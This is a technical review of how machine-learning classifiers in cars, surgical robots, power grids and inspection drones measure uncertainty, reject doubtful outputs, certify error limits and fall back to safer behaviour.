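A classifier can be uncertain because the input does not determine the class, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. In a blurred photograph, a scratch and a hairline crack may look the same, and more photographs of the same quality will not help tell them apart. Uncertainty is epistemic when the classifier lacks knowledge that someone could in principle supply. For example, a classifier that was never trained on images of wasps' nests has no basis for labelling one on a girder, but training it on a few hundred labelled photographs of nests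 would provide that basis.

The distinction depends on the equipment. The scratch and the crack look the same in this camera's images, but a sharper camera or an ultrasonic probe might show a difference.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx et al., 2021) distinguishes two types of rejection. A system can withhold its output because the classes overlap or the model is too simple to separate them (ambiguity rejection), or because the input differs greatly from the training data (novelty rejection). An ordinary neural network classifier supports only ambiguity rejection, because it learns how likely each class is for a given input, not how likely the input is. A model that also learns the distribution of the inputs can support both, but such models are hard to build for inputs with many values, such as images.

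Varshney and Alemzadeh treat the difference between known and unknown probabilities as central to safety. A designer who knows the probabilities can calculate an expected cost and apply the rule above. If they are unknown, the classifier still produces a score, but applying the rule to that score gives a precise but unfounded answer.

### Measures of uncertainty

The simplest measure of uncertainty is 1 minus the top class score. The earlier patch of tissue, with scores of 0.48 for "artery", 0.45 for "vein" and 0.07 for "fat", has an uncertainty of 0.52. This measure takes almost no computation and works with any classifier that outputs scores. In *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring*, Scholz, Hauer and colleagues object that a threshold on the top score by definition misses every error that scores above it, and the rest of the system is most likely to act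 on these errors.

Entropy takes all the scores into account:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_c ln p_c) / ln c

Dividing the entropy by ln c gives a value between 0, when one class has a score of 1, and 1, when all c classes have equal scores. The patch of tissue has an entropy of 0.82. If its scores were 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, the top score would be the same but the entropy would be 0.96. With only two classes, entropy ranks inputs exactly as the top score does. Entropy also misses the same confident errors, since it is calculated from the same scores.

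An ensemble is a group of classifiers trained for the same task, for example with different random starting values or on different parts of the training data. The monitor runs them all on the same input and measures how much they disagree. Suppose five networks give "artery" scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.05 and 0.97. A system that used only the first would accept the label, but the average is 0.80 and one network strongly favours another class. Networks often disagree on unfamiliar inputs because the training data did not determine their behaviour there, so an ensemble can detect some errors that are not apparent from one network's scores. It misses errors that all its members share, which are likely when they learned from the same data. Five networks also need about five times the computing power or time of one, which matters in a car or a relay.

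A monitor can also find the k training examples closest to an input and reject the input if they are too far away. In a variant that Khokhar and colleagues use, the monitor counts how many of these neighbours the classifier assigns to the same class as the input. If only four of seven match, the input lies in a region where small differences change the output. Designers need the distance as well, because an input unlike any training example, such as a wasps' nest, still has nearest neighbours and may match all seven. However, distance is unreliable for images, because two photographs of the same crack in different light can differ more in their pixel values than photographs of a crack and a scratch.

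Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it. Khokhar and colleagues by default use layers that shrink from f values to f/2 and f/4 and then expand back to f, where f is the number of values in the input. Developers train the autoencoder on the classifier's training data, so it learns to restore inputs of that kind. In operation, the monitor calculates the difference between input and restoration:

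reconstruction error = √((x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (x_f − x̂_f)²)

where x̂ is the restored input. A large error suggests that the input is unfamiliar. An autoencoder may still restore some unfamiliar images well if they are simple, such as one of plain paint, and the blurred scratch may also pass because it resembles many training images.

A monitor can compute distance and reconstruction error without the classifier's output, so it can use them to block an input before classification. Such a monitor works with any classifier, and its reason for blocking an input is clear. Its weakness, as Scholz and colleagues note, is that it flags the same inputs for two classifiers even when they make entirely different mistakes.

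One proposal is to train a monitor on the classifier's own mistakes. Developers run the finished classifier on labelled images that it has not seen and calculate the loss for each, −ln(p), where p is the score of the correct class. If the classifier is wrong, the correct class has a score below 0.5, so the loss exceeds 0.693. They mark the images whose loss is above a chosen limit and train a second network, the monitor, to recognise such images. In use, the monitor runs before the classifier and blocks any image that it places in the marked group, even if the classifier would have given a wrong answer a high score. However, the monitor can learn only from mistakes that occur in the labelled images. If those contain no wasps' nests, for example, it has no more basis for judging one than the classifier does.

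Uncertainty measures miss different errors, so Khokhar and colleagues combine nine of them in a monitor called SPROUT. A further component turns the nine values into one decision to accept or reject the classification. Most of these measures do not separate noise from lack of knowledge, so an engineer may not be able to tell from a rejection alone whether to collect more training data or buy a better camera.

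### Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier with two classes shows why a high score can be worthless. Many such classifiers draw a boundary between the classes, measure how far an input lies from it, and convert this distance d into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

The score is 0.5 on the boundary, 0.88 at d = 2, 0.9991 at d = 7 and 0.99995 at d = 10. These scores make sense near the training data, where inputs far from the boundary resemble many examples of one class and few of the other. But an input unlike any training example can also be far from the boundary. The wasps' nest could have d = 10, and the classifier would then label it "crack" or "no crack" with a score of 0.99995.

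Even the strict threshold of 0.999 would accept that label. Raising the threshold further would reject thousands of correct outputs on ordinary inputs before it rejected this one. Recalibration would not help, since developers calibrate on familiar data. Varshney and Alemzadeh call distance from the boundary "fairly meaningless" in regions without training data, and advise always sending a person any input with a rare combination of features. A system can do this only if it separately measures how unusual an input is.

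### Statistical guarantees

A developer cannot tell from any of these measures alone how many errors will remain. Selective classification, the study of classifiers that can decline to answer, offers guarantees of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate among accepted outputs is at most α". α is the limit on the error rate, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails because the developer happened to collect unrepresentative data.

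A developer can choose a threshold by trying many on a set of labelled examples, called the calibration set, and picking the loosest one whose observed error rate is within the limit. This does not guarantee that the error rate on new cases will also be within the limit, because the method favours thresholds that did well on the calibration set by chance. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, found that thresholds chosen this way produced error rates above a 5% limit in about half to three quarters of simulated trials.

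A certified method replaces the observed error rate with an upper confidence limit. If 2 of 200 accepted outputs are wrong, for example, the observed rate is 1%, but the 95% upper limit is about 3.1%. The developer accepts a threshold only if the upper limit is below α. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so Zhou and Wang divide δ among them. To certify a 10% limit at δ = 0.1, they need 73 accepted outputs without an error when choosing among 200 thresholds, compared with 22 for a single threshold fixed in advance.

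Learn then Test is a general method for choosing such settings with a guarantee. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, apply it to software that detects cars in lidar data. They fix a list of thresholds in advance and, starting with the strictest, test the hypothesis that the error rate exceeds α. If the data contradict this hypothesis strongly enough, they move to the next, looser threshold. Otherwise, they stop and use the last threshold that passed. Because the order is fixed, they do not have to divide δ among the thresholds.

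A threshold can also meet the limit by accepting almost no detections. Patel and Jung average the error rate over frames and count a frame without accepted detections as having zero errors. With a 1% limit, a threshold that accepted no detections in more than 99% of frames would pass even if every detection it did accept were wrong. Patel and Jung therefore report retention next to every result that meets the limit.

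Conformal prediction instead outputs a set of classes that is guaranteed to contain the correct one with a probability of at least 1 − α. In a common version, the developer takes n calibration examples and calculates 1 minus the score of the correct class for each. The developer then sorts these values from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, this is the 90th value. If that value is 0.6, the set for a new input contains every class with a score of at least 0.4, so the patch of tissue from earlier gets the set {artery, vein}. A system can reject every input whose set does not contain exactly one class.

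This guarantee holds on average over all inputs, but a system that acts only on single-class sets needs a guarantee for the inputs it accepts. If 90% of 10,000 sets contain the right class, 1,000 do not. If 5,000 of the sets contain a single class and all 1,000 errors are among them, the system is wrong on 20% of the inputs it accepts. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a study of decision models built on language models, attributes high error rates among accepted outputs partly to this difference. The term "coverage" is also confusing because it means the share of inputs accepted in selective classification but the share of sets that contain the right class in conformal prediction.

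An extension called conformal risk control limits the average of a chosen loss instead of the chance that a set misses the right class. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes how a suitable loss could penalise both errors and rejections. The limit still applies to the average over all calibration sets that a developer might have drawn, whereas Learn then Test gives a confidence level for the threshold the developer chose.

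### How many error-free trials a guarantee needs

Learn then Test, in the form above, assumes that the calibration examples are independent draws from one distribution, and its guarantee covers only inputs from that distribution. Conformal prediction makes a slightly weaker assumption, that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new input is equally likely. Successive video frames meet neither condition. In one dataset that Patel and Jung use, labelled frames are half a second apart and show the same cars from almost the same position. Patel and Jung therefore treat a whole recording as one trial unless someone shows that its frames are independent.

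The assumption of independence makes it possible to calculate the smallest amount of data that could support a claim. If the true error rate is α, the chance that n independent trials contain no error is (1 − α)ⁿ. The developer wants this chance to be at most δ, so that a clean result is unlikely to be luck. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − α)

| Limit α | Error-free trials needed at δ = 0.05 |
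|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 |

The first row is the 29 of 29 rule for crack inspectors. At this δ, the number of trials needed is about 3/α when α is small, so a limit ten times stricter needs ten times as many trials. Greater confidence requires fewer additional trials, since reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.005 at α = 0.01 raises the number only from 299 to 528.

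These numbers are minimums and assume a threshold fixed in advance. A single error at α = 0.01 raises the requirement from 299 trials to 473. If the limit applies to accepted outputs, only those count as trials, so a system that accepts 86.5% of its inputs would need about 346 inputs to obtain 299 accepted outputs. A developer who selects a threshold on one set of data needs a separate set to test it.

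If each trial is a 20-second recording, 29,956 trials come to about 166 hours of data. A week of continuous driving on one motorway would produce that much data, but the trials would not all be independent.

### When the conditions change

A guarantee based on mixed data can hide a high error rate in one condition. Suppose a car's object detector has an error rate of 0.5% in clear weather and 5% in rain, and 10% of the calibration recordings are from rain. Its average error rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95%, which meets a 1% limit. In a city where it rains 30% of the time, the same detector with the same threshold has an error rate of 1.85%. A threshold that met the limit separately in clear weather and in rain would meet it under any mixture of the two, as Patel and Jung show, provided that the clear weather and rain the car encounters resemble those in the recordings. But each condition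 needs its own full set of independent trials.

Some distribution shifts are easier to correct than others. *Available Guardrails* (2026) distinguishes a change in how common each class is from a change in what the inputs mean. If cracks become more common but look the same, developers can give more weight to the cracked examples in the calibration set and choose a new threshold, which usually leads to more rejections. The meaning of the inputs would change if a repair crew filled old cracks with a dark sealant, because the same dark lines would now show sound material. The images would look as before, so measures of unfamiliarity would not detect the problem, and only newly labelled examples could reveal it.

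If nothing is known about how the data will shift, no method can guarantee a correct output for every input. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee then requires either assumptions about how the data can change or permission to withhold outputs. A system that withholds outputs may have to reject most of its inputs. Zhou and Wang simulated a detector that had to work on groups absent from its calibration data. Using the strictest threshold from any calibration group kept errors within the limit in almost every trial, but at a 10% limit the detector accepted only about 2% of its inputs.

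## What experiments on rejection have found

The conclusions an experiment on rejection can support depend on how its test data relate to the data used to build the monitor. If researchers split one dataset at random, the test inputs resemble those used to build the monitor, so the result shows only how well it separates right outputs from wrong ones in familiar conditions. If they set a rejection threshold in one condition, such as clear weather, and test it in another, such as rain, they can see whether it still works. Testing whether rejections prevent accidents requires a closed-loop experiment, in which the machine acts on the accepted outputs and each action changes the next input.

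### SPROUT, a monitor trained on other classifiers' mistakes

Khokhar and colleagues tested SPROUT, their monitor that combines up to nine uncertainty measures, on 31 tabular datasets and four image datasets. A classifier called the adjudicator makes the final decision. It uses only the uncertainty values, so the same adjudicator could in principle be used for network traffic, heart rates and hard disks.

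To test this idea on tables with labelled classes, the team trained the adjudicator on 26 datasets and tested it on the other five, repeating this with five different selections. Nine kinds of classifier supplied more than 13 million right and wrong outputs as training examples. For images, the team trained the adjudicator on three datasets and tested it on the fourth, in rotation.

The adjudicator was new to each test dataset, but the classifier and most of the uncertainty measures were trained on one part of it and tested on the rest. The experiment can therefore show that an adjudicator works on a new subject, but not that the whole monitor still works when conditions change after training.

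The training and test data were also not fully separated. In one selection, the team tested on hard disk records from 2020 but trained on data that included a combined set for 2017 to 2020. The combined set is almost exactly as large as the four yearly sets together, so it probably contains the test records. This does not affect the results below.

| Test data | Result with SPROUT |
|---|---|
| SDN20, attacks on computer networks | Errors of a logistic regression classifier fell from 22.63% of outputs to none, with 22.64% of outputs rejected |
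| Food-101, photographs of dishes | Errors of the image network AlexNet fell from 16.69% to 3.28% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs of animals and vehicles | Almost no errors remained, and rejections were few |
| Flower and FER2013, flowers and facial expressions | Errors fell only slightly |
| HAI Pressure, readings from a power plant's control system | Errors fell by at least half, but many remained |

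On SDN20, SPROUT rejected all the errors and almost nothing else. On Food-101, its sensitivity was about 80%, and about one output in 30 was an error that it did not reject. Results also varied between classifiers on similar data. With the neural network TabNet on another network intrusion dataset, SPROUT rejected about as many outputs as there were errors but missed many of the errors, so many of the rejected outputs must have been correct.

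The SDN20 result is less impressive than it looks. Logistic regression is a simple method, and here it was wrong more than one time in five. Several of SPROUT's measures compare its output with that of other classifiers trained for the same task, including XGBoost, which usually performs very well on tables. In the adjudicator for labelled tables, these comparisons carried about 87% of the weight, while the top class score and entropy together carried about 6%. If a monitor can detect almost perfectly when logistic regression is wrong, one of the other classifiers probably has the right answer. The designers could then use that classifier instead and get correct outputs where SPROUT rejects. SPROUT would be more useful if it caught the errors of the best classifier available.

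SPROUT's checking classifiers also slow classification, by a factor of about four on labelled tables and about five on images and unlabelled tables. Designers could avoid the delay by keeping only the top score and entropy, but the adjudicator for labelled tables made little use of them. For images, they carried about a third of the weight, so a monitor that used only these two measures might lose less there.

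Khokhar and colleagues cite self-driving cars, robotic surgery, power management and inspection robots as reasons for their work, but most of their data come from other areas. Of the 31 data tables, 11 concern network intrusion and 10 concern attempts to fool biometric sensors. Seven concern failing hardware, mostly hard disks, though one covers electrical machinery in power plants. The other three come from a sensor network, truck brakes and a power plant control system. None of the image sets shows tissue, roads or damaged structures.

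The power plant readings come closest to one of the four sectors, and SPROUT left many errors there. But both the classifiers and SPROUT's checking classifiers learned without labels in that test, so an operator with labelled records of past failures might get better results.

### Rejection in power networks

*Understanding the limits of snapshot-based fault diagnosis in distribution networks* (2026) tests rejection on a task from the power sector. A classifier identifies the type of fault on a local power network from one snapshot of readings from three sensors. On networks with 13 and 123 nodes, it was right for 90 to 92% of snapshots. Passing the least certain 13 to 16% to a slower method raised accuracy on the rest to 99%. On a 34-node network, passing on 4% was enough to reach that accuracy.

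Suppose the classifier is 90% accurate before rejection and rejects 16% of 10,000 snapshots. Of the 8,400 it accepts, 84 are wrong. The rejected snapshots therefore include 916 of the 1,000 errors and 684 of the 9,000 correct outputs, so the classifier rejects about 92% of the errors (its sensitivity) and keeps about 92% of the correct outputs (its retention).

High-impedance faults, such as a line lying on dry ground, were 2.1 to 2.7 times as common among the rejected snapshots as in the whole dataset. Rejecting these snapshots would help only if the slower method could identify the fault before it started a fire.

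The classifier's top score worked slightly better than a measure based on the nearest training snapshots. Neither needs a set of checking classifiers, so a monitor using either would add little delay. The 99% figure is optimistic because it comes from ranking the test snapshots and finding how many could be kept at that accuracy, whereas a utility would have to fix its threshold before seeing new faults. Zhou and Wang's simulations showed how often a threshold chosen without a correction for chance then exceeds its limit.

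This study concerns diagnosis, which is easier to delay than a control action. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) proposes a safety shield for learned programs that operate a grid. Such shields normally block any action that would break a physical limit, however certain the program is. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for these programs, lists safety and human supervision among the open problems. There seem to be no trials from 2025 or 2026 in which a grid controller hands over to an operator because it is too uncertain.

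The usual detection trials for inspection robots do not measure whether a model can identify its own errors, so developers who rely on rejection would have to test it separately.

### A LiDAR threshold in new conditions

Patel and Jung tested how changing conditions affect rejection thresholds. Their detector finds cars in lidar data with an ensemble of four networks. One of its two uncertainty measures rises when the networks' estimates of a car's position and size diverge, and the other rises when their confidence that a car is present falls. Each threshold applied to only one measure.

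Patel and Jung used Learn then Test to choose thresholds in one condition and applied them unchanged in another, using two public collections of driving recordings, KITTI and nuScenes. They switched between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between the two collections, in both directions. Switching collections also changed the detector, because they had trained a separate ensemble on each.

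The researchers limited the false acceptance proportion, the share of wrong detections among those accepted in a frame, averaged over all frames. They set target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and limits of 5% and 10% for exploration only, before calculating any outcome, so they could not choose a limit afterwards to suit the results.

For each threshold, they calculated a 95% confidence interval for the false acceptance proportion in the new condition and compared it with the limit. The intervals in this table are invented.

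| Example interval, with a limit of 10% | Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 4% to 8% | Applicable | The data show that the threshold meets the limit |
| 12% to 20% | Not applicable | The data show that the threshold exceeds the limit |
| 7% to 14% | Not determined | The data show neither |

At the 0.1% and 0.01% limits, there were too few data to choose any threshold in the first place.

Patel and Jung examined 240 outcomes, each from a different combination of transfer, uncertainty measure, limit and random division of the data. They could decide 168 of them when they counted every frame as independent. At the 1% limit, only the transfer of the threshold on position and size from nuScenes to KITTI failed in all five random divisions.

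Some thresholds did meet the 1% limit on false detections in the new condition, but their retention was at most 29%, so they discarded most of the real cars that the detector had found. Thresholds chosen in the new condition itself reached a median retention of at most 33%, so the transfer was not the main reason. Retention also leaves out cars that the detector never found. On nuScenes, the detector matched only about 40% of the labelled cars before any threshold applied. If that share held in every condition, 29% retention would leave about 12% of the labelled cars for the path-planning software. A finished product should find more, because the labels include distant and partly hidden cars and the nuScenes networks had received only about half the usual training.

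### Why the threshold failed in rain

A monitor can separate correct detections from wrong ones equally well in two conditions and still accept more errors in one of them. Patel and Jung measured separation by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. For the measure of confidence that a car is present, the AUROC was 0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain. However, with a threshold chosen at the 10% limit, the false acceptance proportion rose from 0.09 in clear weather to 0.17 in rain.

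One reason is that 33% of detections were wrong in clear weather and 42% were wrong in rain. The table applies these shares to 1,000 detections in each condition. For illustration, it uses a threshold that accepts 50% of correct detections and 14% of wrong ones in both conditions.

| | Clear weather | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 670 | 580 |
| Wrong detections | 330 | 420 |
| Correct detections accepted | 335 | 290 |
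| Wrong detections accepted | 46 | 59 |
| Wrong share of accepted detections | 12% | 17% |

Patel and Jung measured the same shares when they pooled all accepted detections. Averaging by frame made the increase larger because the wrong detections were distributed differently across frames. A frame whose only accepted detection is wrong counts as 100% wrong, however many good detections other frames contain.

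A threshold can fail on new data even when the uncertainty measure separates correct from wrong detections better there. For the measure of disagreement on position and size, AUROC was 0.749 on nuScenes and 0.905 on KITTI. But the typical uncertainty of a correct detection was only 0.12 on KITTI, compared with 0.23 on nuScenes, so a threshold set on nuScenes was too lenient for KITTI. At the 10% limit, it accepted about 25% of the wrong detections on KITTI and 8% on nuScenes. AUROC revealed the problem only for distant cars, where separation got worse. Developers who report only AUROC could therefore miss failures like those in rain or when a threshold from nuScenes is used on KITTI.

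A threshold chosen in the harder condition can still exceed the limit in the easier one. Thresholds chosen on far cars and applied to near cars, or chosen in rain and applied in clear weather, met the 10% limit in all five divisions. At the 1% limit, however, one threshold chosen on far cars and applied to near cars on nuScenes exceeded the limit in three of the five.

All these outcomes were calculated as if neighbouring frames were independent, which they are not. When Patel and Jung counted each whole recording as one unit, they could decide only 5 of the 240 outcomes, all "applicable" at the exploratory 10% limit. Choosing a threshold at the 1% limit requires 299 error-free recordings, and testing it requires at least another 368. The nuScenes collection had 150 recordings for these tests.

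The evidence about rain is even weaker. It comes from 24 recordings that also differ from the clear-weather ones in location and traffic, so it does not establish that rain itself made the threshold fail. More separate drives in the rain would help more than longer ones. SPROUT's perfect score on SDN20 warrants similar caution, because network records from the same attack are likely to resemble each other.

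### Detecting failures of surgical robots

Learned surgical policies output movements instead of classes, but a monitor can still decide whether to let the robot continue.

In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025), a research version of the da Vinci robot pulled pieces of chicken and beef into target shapes. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulated needle insertion. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on two simulated tasks and two that a real robot performed on artificial tissue.

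| | Soft tissue (2025) | Suturing (2025) | World model (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 40 | 56 | 400 |
| Failures detected | 19 of 21 | No rate reported | 306 of 320 |
| False alarms | 4 of 19 successful runs | No rate reported | 2 of 80 successful runs |
| Time of alarm | At the first time step | 22 steps after a needle fell, in one example | 0.98 seconds after the failure began, on average |
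| Response to alarm | A person took over | None | None |

The soft tissue figures are for the better of two thresholds, and the world model figures are for a camera mounted near the instrument.

Thompson and colleagues ran five networks and measured how much their proposed movements differed. The amount of disagreement, the usual measure for an ensemble, hardly distinguished successful runs from failed ones. The change in disagreement at the first time step distinguished them much better, because disagreement tended to fall more sharply in successful runs. The team set the thresholds on 30 earlier trials and tested them on 40 new ones.

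With only 21 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 71% to 97%. The mix of trials may also have made detection easier. In earlier tests, the robot succeeded in all 20 familiar cases but only one of 15 unfamiliar ones, such as those with a poor grasp point. If the 40 trials had a similar mix, few of them were borderline.

The position threshold set on chicken also worked on beef, with one missed failure and one false alarm in 20 trials. On a task that used both of its arms, the robot requested help in seven of ten trials, though only one trial needed it. As with the lidar detector, a threshold that still works after one change in conditions may not work after another.

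In the suturing simulation, Empleo and colleagues plotted the alarms but let the robot continue. Disagreement between the policies rose clearly when the camera had an unfamiliar view. A dropped needle was harder to detect, possibly because the gripper or the practice tissue usually hid it from the camera. In the table's example, the needle fell at step 8 and the alarm came at step 30. Empleo and colleagues also point out that policies can disagree when there are several good ways to perform a movement. An alarm may then stop a robot that would have succeeded.

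### When uncertainty is the wrong signal

Huang and colleagues used a world model, which predicts how the camera image should change when the robot makes a given movement. The model learned only from successful demonstrations. The detector compares the actual camera image with the model's prediction and raises an alarm if they differ too much.

To set each threshold, the team recorded 19 successful runs of a task and used the highest score in any of them. If a new successful run is comparable to those 19, its highest score has a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest of all, so the false alarm rate per run should be at most 5%. Empleo and colleagues instead allowed a 5% chance of error at each prediction. If a run had 20 independent predictions, about 64% of normal runs would trigger at least one alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

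Huang and colleagues also tried an alarm based on the world model's uncertainty, measured by how much its predictions varied. With the camera near the instrument, this alarm detected only 4.1% of failures, compared with 95.6% for the difference between expectation and observation. An adapted version of Thompson and colleagues' method detected 32.2%. When the needle slipped in the gripper, the adapted method detected none of 20 failures and the world model detected all of them. The policies could still agree on the next movement even though the previous one hadn't had its intended effect. Huang and colleagues used a different kind of policy and three networks instead of five, so the comparison is not a replication, but it does show that a policy can fail without becoming more uncertain.

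The high detection rate depended on the camera and the kind of failure. The same method detected only 46.2% of failures with a fixed camera that showed the whole workspace. With the camera near the instrument, it detected 98.7% of the failures that the researchers had caused, for example by opening the gripper, but 87.8% of those that occurred naturally, which is probably a better guide to ordinary use.

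The 0.98-second delay is measured from the start of the failure, so the detector gives no advance warning. Average delays ranged from 0.07 seconds when simulated blood covered the image to 3.44 seconds when the robot started from an unfamiliar arrangement. A one-second delay may be acceptable for a slipping needle, but a cut can be complete by then. Thompson and colleagues' detector raises its alarm before most of the movement has taken place, but raises more false alarms.

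The difference matters more when failures are rare. If one manipulation in 100 fails, then at the rates in the table, the soft tissue detector would raise about 23 false alarms for every correct one, and the world model detector would raise between two and three.

### What happened when robots acted on the alarms

Thompson and colleagues had a person finish the task whenever the monitor requested help. Without help, 52.5% of the 40 trials would have failed, and with it 5% did. The lower failure rate is for the robot and the person together. The person finished 23 of the tasks, and the robot completed 15 by itself and failed in the other two. The retention was about 79%, meaning that 15 of the 19 trials that needed no help triggered no alarm. The study also reports this figure as the share of trials in which the robot could work autonomously, although it leaves out the trials that needed help.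 The tissue was not alive, so the experiment did not test whether a surgeon could take over in time to stop bleeding.

*Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used rejection without a handover. The robot's policy plans a sequence of up to 25 movements from one set of images. A monitor generates a second sequence from slightly different random starting values and finds the step where the two diverge too far. The robot carries out the movements before that step, takes new images and plans again.

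In tests on artificial tissue, this raised the success rate from 55% to 60% for handling a needle and from 55% to 80% for lifting and cutting out a piece of tissue. With 20 trials per method, these are gains of one and five successes, so even the larger one could be due to chance. Su and colleagues give no false alarm rate, but a false alarm does little harm here because the robot only has to plan again.

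Part of the benefit may also come from planning more often. In a separate comparison with ten runs per method, the robot completed the cut in four runs when it always carried out the longest sequence, six when it used the best fixed length, and seven when the monitor chose the length.

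## What the machine does after a rejection

A rejection prevents harm only if the machine then does something safer than acting on the rejected output. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, found that most research on such monitors does not investigate what should happen after a monitor raises a warning.

### Kinds of fallback

The simplest fallback is to stop, as the saw does. A machine can also continue with reduced function. For example, a car can slow down, or if its classifier cannot tell a car from a truck, it can use the broader class "vehicle", which is often enough for keeping a distance. The machine can also switch to a simpler controller whose behaviour engineers have verified, or hand over to a person. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) gives a similar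 list. Designers can combine these fallbacks, for instance by slowing the car while it waits for a person to answer.

A fail-safe design brings the machine to a safe state when something fails, even if the machine then stops doing its job. A fail-operational design keeps the machine working after a failure, perhaps less well, for at least as long as it needs to reach a safe state. Continuing to work usually requires spare sensors, computers and power supplies, so designers reserve fail-operational designs for machines that cannot simply stop.

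Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, used both approaches in its driverless cars. The engineering firm Exponent describes the company's five "degraded states" in a crash analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator.

| State | Problem | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A malfunction that creates no hazard | Works normally for the rest of the shift |
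| 2 | A tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Finishes its trip under stricter driving limits and returns for repair |
| 3 | A malfunction that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over to a safe place at the roadside |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Uses a secondary system to slow gradually and steer clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

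The car has fewer options as more of its systems fail, and in state 5 it stops in its lane regardless of the traffic behind it. The scale covers only malfunctions that the car detects, so a car that misclassifies a pedestrian with high confidence stays in full operation.

### Passing control to a verified backup

Engineers call the usual switching design a simplex architecture. It has a high-performance controller, which may contain learned components, a simpler backup controller, and a monitor that selects which controller operates the motors and brakes. The safety argument depends on the monitor and the backup, so engineers do not have to verify the high-performance controller. However, the monitor must switch while the backup can still prevent harm.

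Suppose an inspection robot moves at a constant speed v towards a stationary obstacle, and its backup controller can only brake. The monitor checks the distance every T seconds, the brakes take t seconds to respond, and the robot then decelerates at a. The monitor must switch when

distance to obstacle ≤ v × (T + t) + v² / (2a)

At 2 metres per second, with T = 0.1 seconds, t = 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, this distance is 1.6 metres. After the monitor switches to the backup, the robot still needs 1.4 metres to stop. If the monitor switches only when the obstacle is 1.2 metres away, the robot will hit it even though the backup works as verified.

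A laser scanner can measure this distance without classifying anything. Many machines lack such an independent measurement. As Ferreira and colleagues point out, it is often hard to design a simple controller that does not rely on machine learning to perceive its surroundings. If a car's backup controller takes its list of obstacles from the same learned detector as the main controller, it inherits the detector's mistakes. When the monitor rejects the detector's output, the backup has no list of obstacles to use.

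The backup also needs to be switched on, and Volvo's emergency braking was off in the Tempe crash. Designers need a rule for when to return control, because a machine that switches back after a single accepted output could alternate between controllers several times a second.

### Where stopping is a hazard

If a surgical robot is holding a bleeding vessel shut when its monitor rejects the tissue label, "stop" could mean opening the jaws, withdrawing the instrument or freezing in place. Opening the jaws restarts the bleeding, and withdrawing the instrument with the jaws closed can tear the vessel. Freezing is better for a few seconds, but the patient's breathing moves the tissue against the rigid instrument. A suitable fallback would keep the jaws closed with a steady force, let the arm give way slightly as the tissue moves, and block any new cut until the surgeon takes over. Holding the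 vessel and moving with the tissue require force sensors and a conventional controller, but no tissue classifier.

In the fast lane of a motorway, hard braking can cause a collision from behind. Ferreira and colleagues warn that emergency braking may be unsafe there and that handing over to a driver is hazardous when the situation needs a fast reaction. Slowing gently is safer for the traffic behind, but the car has to keep driving while it slows. At 65 mph (105 km/h), a car that slows at 2 metres per second squared needs about 15 seconds and 210 metres to stop. If it must also cross two lanes to reach the hard shoulder, it has to detect the vehicles in them. The car therefore needs a fail-operational design, with a second way of perceiving the road that still works when the first is in doubt.

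A relay must act before a human could be consulted, and its breaker has to be either open or closed. Designers could run a conventional relay on the same measurements and use its output whenever the learned relay rejects its own, which would add almost no delay. But the conventional relay performs worst on the faults that justify a learned one, such as a line lying on dry ground. In the fault diagnosis study described earlier, these faults were more than twice as common among rejected snapshots as overall. Rejection would therefore pass many of the hardest cases to a device that is worse at detecting them, and that device's settings would determine the balance between dependability and security.

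A drone above a working chemical plant can hover only while its battery lasts and it can hold its position. If it cuts its motors, it falls on pipes or people. It needs a clear spot to land, and finding one can require another classifier, since Ferreira and colleagues cite emergency landing as a task in which drones need neural networks to detect pedestrians. Planners can avoid the need for this second classifier by choosing landing places before the flight and having staff keep them clear. A rejected crack label is much easier to handle, because the drone can take a sharper photograph and classify again.

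### False rejections and the cost of waiting

Suppose a car's monitor checks 10 frames a second and rejects 1% of correct outputs. That is one false rejection every 10 seconds on average. If each one triggered braking or a call to the driver, the car would be impractical to use.

One remedy is to react only after three rejections in a row. If the errors in successive frames are independent, the chance that three given frames are all falsely rejected is 0.01³, or one in a million, and the car reacts needlessly about once in 28 hours. The rule delays the reaction by two frames, or 0.2 seconds, in which the car travels 2.8 metres at 50 km/h and 7.2 metres at 130 km/h.

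Successive frames are seldom independent, because low sun or a dirty lens affects many in a row. Suppose the monitor wrongly rejects 1% of frames, but each false rejection has a 90% chance of being followed by another. False rejections then come in bursts averaging 10 frames, about one burst every 100 seconds. The 81% of bursts that last at least three frames still interrupt the car needlessly, about once every two minutes.

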